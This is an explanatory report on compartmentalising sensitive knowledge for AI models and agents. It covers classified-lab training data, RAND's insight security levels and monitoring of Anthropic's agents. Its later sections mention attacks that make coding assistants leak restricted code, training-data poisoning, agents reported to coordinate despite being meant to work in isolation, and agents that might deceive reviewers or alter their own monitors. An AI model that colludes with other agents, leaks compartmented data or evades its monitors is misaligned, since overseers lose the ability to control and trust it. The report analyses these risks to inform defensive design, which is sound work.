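Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 documents in the three active Sigma categories: 1,000 in Sigma 14, 6,000 in Sigma 15 and 3,000 in Sigma 20. No document is in more than one category. The laboratory has 100 users with these authorizations:

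| Authorizations | Users |
|---|---|
| Sigma 15 only | 50 |
| Sigmas 14 and 15 | 25 |
| Sigma 20 only | 15 |
| Sigmas 14 and 20 | 6 |
| All three | 4 |

A model trained on everything would serve four people. The matching method would instead choose a Sigma 15 model, because 79 users can each read 6,000 documents, for a total of 474,000 lines. The next best choice, a model for Sigmas 14 and 15, has 29 users and 7,000 documents, or 203,000 lines. The Sigma 15 model would leave 21 people without a model and would not help the vulnerability specialists with vulnerabilities.

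| Design | Models or parts to train | Documents processed | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per category | 3 | 10,000 | 100, but no model combines categories |
| One model per combination in use | 5 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Retrieval | None | None | 100 |
| Switchable experts | 3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| One model on everything | 1 | 10,000 | 4 |

With three categories, there are at most seven combinations. With ten there could be 1,023, although few laboratories would need them all.

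Switchable experts look best among the trained designs, but the example favors them. A real report may contain both Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 information. The laboratory can't train either expert on such a report, because some users of each expert lack authorization for the other category, so it would need a fourth expert. If a reviewer later moves a report from Sigma 15 to Sigma 14, the laboratory must also retrain the Sigma 15 expert, whereas with retrieval it only has to change the report's label.

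Suppose someone mistakenly lets a user with only Sigma 15 authorization use the model trained on everything. At the 1.6 percent extraction rate from the math test, she could recover 64 of the 4,000 documents closed to her. She would probably recover fewer word for word, since the test supplied the opening of each document, but she could learn the contents of other documents in paraphrase.

None of the trained designs fully meets the rule on specific need to know, because hardly any of the 79 people with Sigma 15 authorization need all 6,000 documents. A program could sensibly train its model on weapon data that nearly all its staff need, such as common engineering records, and use retrieval for Sigma documents. The staff would get a model that is good at their work, and each Sigma report would still have its own list of readers.

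### Models already on classified machines

OpenAI's model runs on Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, under a deal with the government that also involves Microsoft, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

OpenAI trained the model before it arrived, so Los Alamos did not face the mixing problem in the model's weights. If researchers only ask it questions and give it documents, the weights do not change, and access depends on what the system puts into each prompt. Stored conversations also need protection, because a physicist who pastes part of a Sigma 15 report into a question creates another copy of that part on a machine that three laboratories share.

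Need-to-know is harder to maintain if a laboratory trains the model further on its own records. When Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained a prototype together, the software averaged their weights into one model, so none of them can later withdraw its contribution by removing a part, as it could with FlexOlmo. Shi and colleagues also warn that privacy attacks can target the updates exchanged in this kind of training.

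### Access terms for the Genesis platform

The American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy is building for the Genesis Mission, will face the same problem across many more organizations. The executive order in the Federal Register calls for the platform to offer proprietary, federal and open datasets, and foundation models for different sciences. Access must follow the law on classification, privacy and intellectual property.

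The order describes its terms for outside partners in strict language but gives little detail. The Secretary of Energy must set "uniform and stringent" processes for access to datasets, models and computing environments. The Secretary must also establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users, and standard agreements for using data and sharing models. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the order refers to no new or existing regulations.

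Vetting a user establishes that she is trustworthy, but not which models she may use if each was trained on several agencies' data. To decide that, the department needs a record of every model's training data, and the executive order provides for part of it. Within 120 days, or by 24 March 2026, the Secretary had to identify a first set of data and models for the mission, with tracking of their origins. If the department keeps those records for every later model, it can check a user's permissions against a model's training data, as Bhatt and colleagues propose.

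The order also set a target of 21 August 2026 for demonstrating a first working capability on at least one scientific challenge. The department has since unveiled the platform, but that is little evidence of how well it keeps one organization's data from another's users. The first annual report on the platform's status and use is due to the President by 24 November 2026, and the order does not require the department to publish it.

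## Dividing research knowledge among people and AI agents

A laboratory can leave a report out of a model's training data, but the researcher who wrote it still knows what it says. A researcher at an AI company may know a technique that makes training much cheaper, and she could explain it to a friend over dinner.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on model weights to research knowledge. Its definition includes better ways to train a model, techniques that developers apply after the main training, and ways to run a finished model faster or get better answers from it. It excludes weights, raw data and methods that are already public.

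### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A valuable idea can fit in a few sentences. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, depends on a fairly compact mechanism for relating each part of a text to the other parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts they consulted thought an idea as important as the transformer could leak if someone overheard a phone call.

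A research insight usually exists in several places. A training recipe, for example, may be in code, in a design document, on a slide for executives, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model's weights by weeks does almost nothing to protect the recipe.

A stolen technique could also save a well-equipped rival a lot of computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company using two-year-old methods needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result.

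However, some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while a weapon design can stay sensitive for decades. If a company takes three months to approve a researcher's access to a technique that rivals will rediscover in six, she can use it for only three months before they have it too.

### What 20 experts told RAND

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten contributed separately, and RAND interviewed eight experts to get more detail. Participants filled in worksheets about which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and which defenses would work. RAND turned their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attackers and defenses to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

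The group included four specialists in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so its judgments are better evidence of how secrets leak than of how much the controls would slow research. The full scores are missing from the appendix where RAND says they appear, so outsiders can't check how closely the experts agreed about a particular attack.

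Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could get at an insight, in nine categories:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | Using a known flaw in old software |
| Misusing real credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking access controls | 2 | Defeating a login system |
| Going around access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy |
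| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code from a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Indirect access to data or networks | 9 | Listening in on a meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Compromising a supplier's software |

Thirty-eight of these come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve what people see, hear or remember: former employees, conversations meant to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is corrupting training data so that a model later passes on secrets.

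Participants ranked human intelligence as the most serious category. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five groups of attackers as its security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A company can choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

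| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Some other measures added |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | Monitoring of devices and networks |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | Background checks, a ban on personal devices, software that looks for unusual behavior |
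| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and two people for the most sensitive insights | Soundproof rooms, travel rules, reviews of publications |
| ISL5 | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers for the top compartments | Government-style clearances, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

As written, ISL4 is stricter in one respect than the published weapons rules, which allow an authorized engineer to read a Sigma 14 report alone.

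Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to slow work noticeably, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates. At ISL4, people with access to the most sensitive insights would have to disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure. People in highly privileged jobs would have to take vacations, so that a stand-in might notice any misuse. At ISL5, the company would make no exceptions to its strictest rules even if its systems were down.

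The highest security levels may also require government help with vetting and years of work on buildings, so RAND advises companies that might want to reach those levels to start planning now. It expects protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting model weights does, because the rules have to cover everyday conversations and documents.

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against a foreign government.

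They also disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's insights is worth so much lost productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would disrupt work. RAND leaves the decision to each company.

### One question at each level

To show how the compartments would work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company where one team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, whose team chooses training data, wants to know how the recipe's savings depend on the data.

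With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, she opens the recipe in the other team's files, as any employee could. At ISL2, her manager asks that team's leader, who sends her a summary of how the savings vary with the data but withholds the recipe.

At ISL3, the recipe team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and Dr. Chen's has SUMMIT. A researcher with ALPINE access writes the summary, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. At ISL4, two ALPINE staff must approve the transfer. Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique marker that would identify the copy as hers if it leaked, and her computer tracks every document she bases on it.

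At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a drive to a handoff point.

At ISL2 and above, somebody else decides how much of the answer Dr. Chen sees. An accurate summary can still leave out a detail that only she would recognize as important, such as that the recipe works badly on computer code. At ISL2 she can ask a second question the same afternoon, but at ISL5 a second question requires another review and another drive.

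More compartments make theft harder, because at ISL5 a thief needs a separate operation against each one. But the number of boundaries that researchers might have to cross grows faster than the number of compartments. Four compartments form 6 pairs, while 12 form 66. Most pairs will have little to exchange, but a company can't always predict which ones will have more.

### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI's compartments have had the most press coverage. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that while the company was developing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, only employees with access to the project could discuss it with the people working on it, even in shared offices. OpenAI called this "information tenting".

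Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's compartment rules who complained, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the rules. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the compartments, called tents, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

These articles appear to depend on a single Financial Times report. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says that report cited unnamed people close to OpenAI. The articles are reasonable evidence that OpenAI used tents and that some employees disliked them, but weak evidence of how much time anyone lost.

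A company can fix the fault behind the "everything or nothing" complaint. An engineer who needs one result from a project should be able to get it without joining the whole project. A summary like the one Dr. Chen gets at ISL2 takes little work, but somebody in the tent must have time to write it.

OpenAI reportedly sped up its security work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek had not commented on the accusation when the articles appeared. Tents do little to stop distillation, because it uses answers the finished product gives to customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that outsiders can easily notice the general idea of a reasoning model, so a tent could keep that idea secret only until the product came out.

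AI companies seem to have published little about their research compartments since 2025, although some have published detailed lists of their controls on weights.

### How much a shorter list helps

Part of the case for compartments is simple arithmetic. Let q be the chance that a person who knows an insight leaks it within a year, whether deliberately or by accident. If n people know it and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

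1 − (1 − q)^n

The values of q below are invented.

| People who know the insight | Chance of a leak in a year, q = 0.1% | Chance of a leak in a year, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

At the lower value of q, cutting the list from 500 people to 50 reduces the risk by 34 percentage points. Cutting it further to 10 reduces the risk by only 4 more points and probably hinders research more per person removed, because those 40 people are likely to have real uses for the insight. If q is 1 percent, a list of 50 is still risky, and teaching people what not to discuss at conferences may help as much as shortening the list.

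Former employees count towards n because they still know what they learned, so n keeps growing as people leave and others replace them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a technology company employee who allegedly uploaded proprietary information and left to start his own company. Investigators can find the record of an upload, but there may be no record when someone leaves with a technique they remember.

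Compartments can also make teams repeat each other's failed experiments. Knowing that an idea does not work saves money, and RAND treats such knowledge as part of an algorithmic insight. A failed one-week experiment on 1,000 chips costs $336,000 at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. If five isolated teams each run it, the company spends $1.68 million on the same result.

A shared list of failures would prevent this, but it would also help a rival by showing which ideas to skip and hinting at what the company was trying instead. The company could let researchers ask whether anyone had tested a particular idea, without letting them browse the whole list, and could keep a record of their questions.

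### Safety reviewers outside the compartment

Compartments can hide information from the people whose job is to find dangers. A safety researcher outside a project might test the finished model thoroughly but never learn that its training rewarded it for concealing mistakes. Reviewers may approve a model without realizing that anything was missing, because a missing file doesn't stop their work the way it usually stops an engineer's.

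There seems to be no public case of a compartment causing an AI company's safety review to fail. But such a failure would be hard for outsiders to discover, so the lack of cases is only mildly reassuring.

One answer is to give a few reviewers access to every compartment. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its employees have. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says the evaluators are also meant to verify safety practices and report incidents.

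If a company divides its employees into compartments, however, an evaluator with access comparable to an employee's might see only one compartment. Her agreement should therefore list every compartment, including any that stay closed to her, so that she can at least report which parts of the company she could not examine.

A reviewer who can see everything is also the person a spy would most like to recruit. At ISL5, staff in the most sensitive compartments are not allowed to have access to any other compartment at the same time. A company that followed this rule literally could not let any reviewer see all of its most sensitive compartments. It could instead assign a separate reviewer to each one and let the reviewers share their conclusions without describing the techniques. But they might miss a danger that arises only when a model combines two techniques.

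Reviewers can answer some questions without knowing the techniques. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to Globaïa, a secondary source, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study whether AI was speeding up AI research. From internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Evaluators can make such an estimate from results and interviews, but they probably have to read a training method to judge whether it is safe.

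### What an AI agent needs to know

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Agents now do a large share of the research that these compartments are supposed to protect.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives figures that Anthropic reported about itself in September 2026. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or worked closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

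Anthropic calculated the shares from its own records, including Slack messages, so they depend on its judgment of who led each task. Even if the shares are somewhat too high, the change since RAND's 2025 workshop is large. RAND's levels cover AI mostly as a coding assistant, and their rules on travel and relationships have no obvious meaning for an AI agent.

Need-to-know rules are designed for a reader who works through a few documents and remembers some of them. An AI agent looking for the cause of a fault can search a whole codebase in minutes, and may have good reason to, because the cause could be anywhere in it. Unlike a person, the agent retains nothing after the task if the company deletes its notes and does not train a model on its work.

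The main danger is that an agent reveals information its user isn't allowed to read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to every file could reveal restricted methods in its suggestions. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that exposed code and secrets from private projects.

Suppose Dr. Chen asks an agent to fix a bug in the program that loads her training data. Her company has to decide whose permissions the agent should have.

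| What the agent may read | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The whole codebase | It can find the fault wherever it is | Its answer could reveal the ALPINE recipe |
| Everything Dr. Chen may read | It can't show her anything new | It can read much more than the task needs |
| Only files for this task, with more on request | Closest to a specific need to know | Something has to judge each request |

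The last option would be tedious for a human engineer but is practical for an agent, because software can grant permission for one task and remove it afterwards. The agent can also record a reason for each file it opens. Since a model can easily produce a plausible reason, auditors should compare the reasons with the changes the agent made.

The agent can often use restricted code without reading it. It might run the ALPINE program on a small test and look only at the result. If the fault seems to be inside that program, a second agent with ALPINE access could search for it and say only whether it is there. Dr. Chen would get her answer in minutes, so agents could make compartments much less inconvenient.

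A longer answer is riskier because the ALPINE agent might include too much, either by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. A person with ALPINE access should therefore read any answer longer than a short, fixed reply before it goes to SUMMIT.

The company also has to control agents' notes and the records of their work. If agents write notes in a shared file, or the company trains its next model on those records, the recipe could spread to agents in every compartment. At ISL2, a company already has to review any plan to train a model on highly sensitive insights and keep that model within the same security boundary as those insights.

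### Whether a second copy is a second person

At ISL4, nobody may access the most sensitive insights alone. A company might try to meet this rule by having one copy of a model request access and another copy approve it.

A second copy of the same model, used as the second approver, can understand the task and check the thousandth request as carefully as the first. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so by the formula for two-person rules, the second approval could add almost nothing. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had coordinated with one another, which is another reason not to assume that agents are independent.

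A second copy can still catch slips, especially if it sees the original request and the proposed action but not the first copy's explanation. The company should count it as an error check, not as a second person.

A model from another developer would probably make somewhat different mistakes, although developers train on much of the same public text. But that model would have to read some of the secrets it was guarding. ISL4 bars coding assistants that send data to outside companies, so the model would have to run on the company's own machines.

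A copy is also harder to replace than a human partner. When a weapons plant takes an unreliable technician off duty, her colleagues can keep working. If a company discovers that one copy of a model deceives its reviewers, it has to suspect every other copy and might have to stop thousands of agents at once.

However, people cannot approve everything that agents do. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Reviewing them for ten seconds each would take about 17,000 full-time staff. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

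According to Mint, Anthropic relies mostly on automatic monitoring. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person.

These figures, which also come from Anthropic, do not measure how many bad actions the monitors missed. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely break rules or that the monitors rarely detect it when they do. Anthropic could estimate how many violations go undetected by planting harmless ones and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors are versions of Claude, they may have the same blind spots as the agents they check.

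A company should reserve human approval for actions that change who can learn a secret, such as giving an agent access to another compartment, moving material out of its compartment, or training a model on restricted records. Changes to the monitor should also require approval, because an agent that could alter the monitor would no longer be independently checked. If agents made 200 such requests a day and each took ten minutes to review, five people could handle them. Each reviewer would need access to the compartments involved and should not be the person who gave the agent its task.
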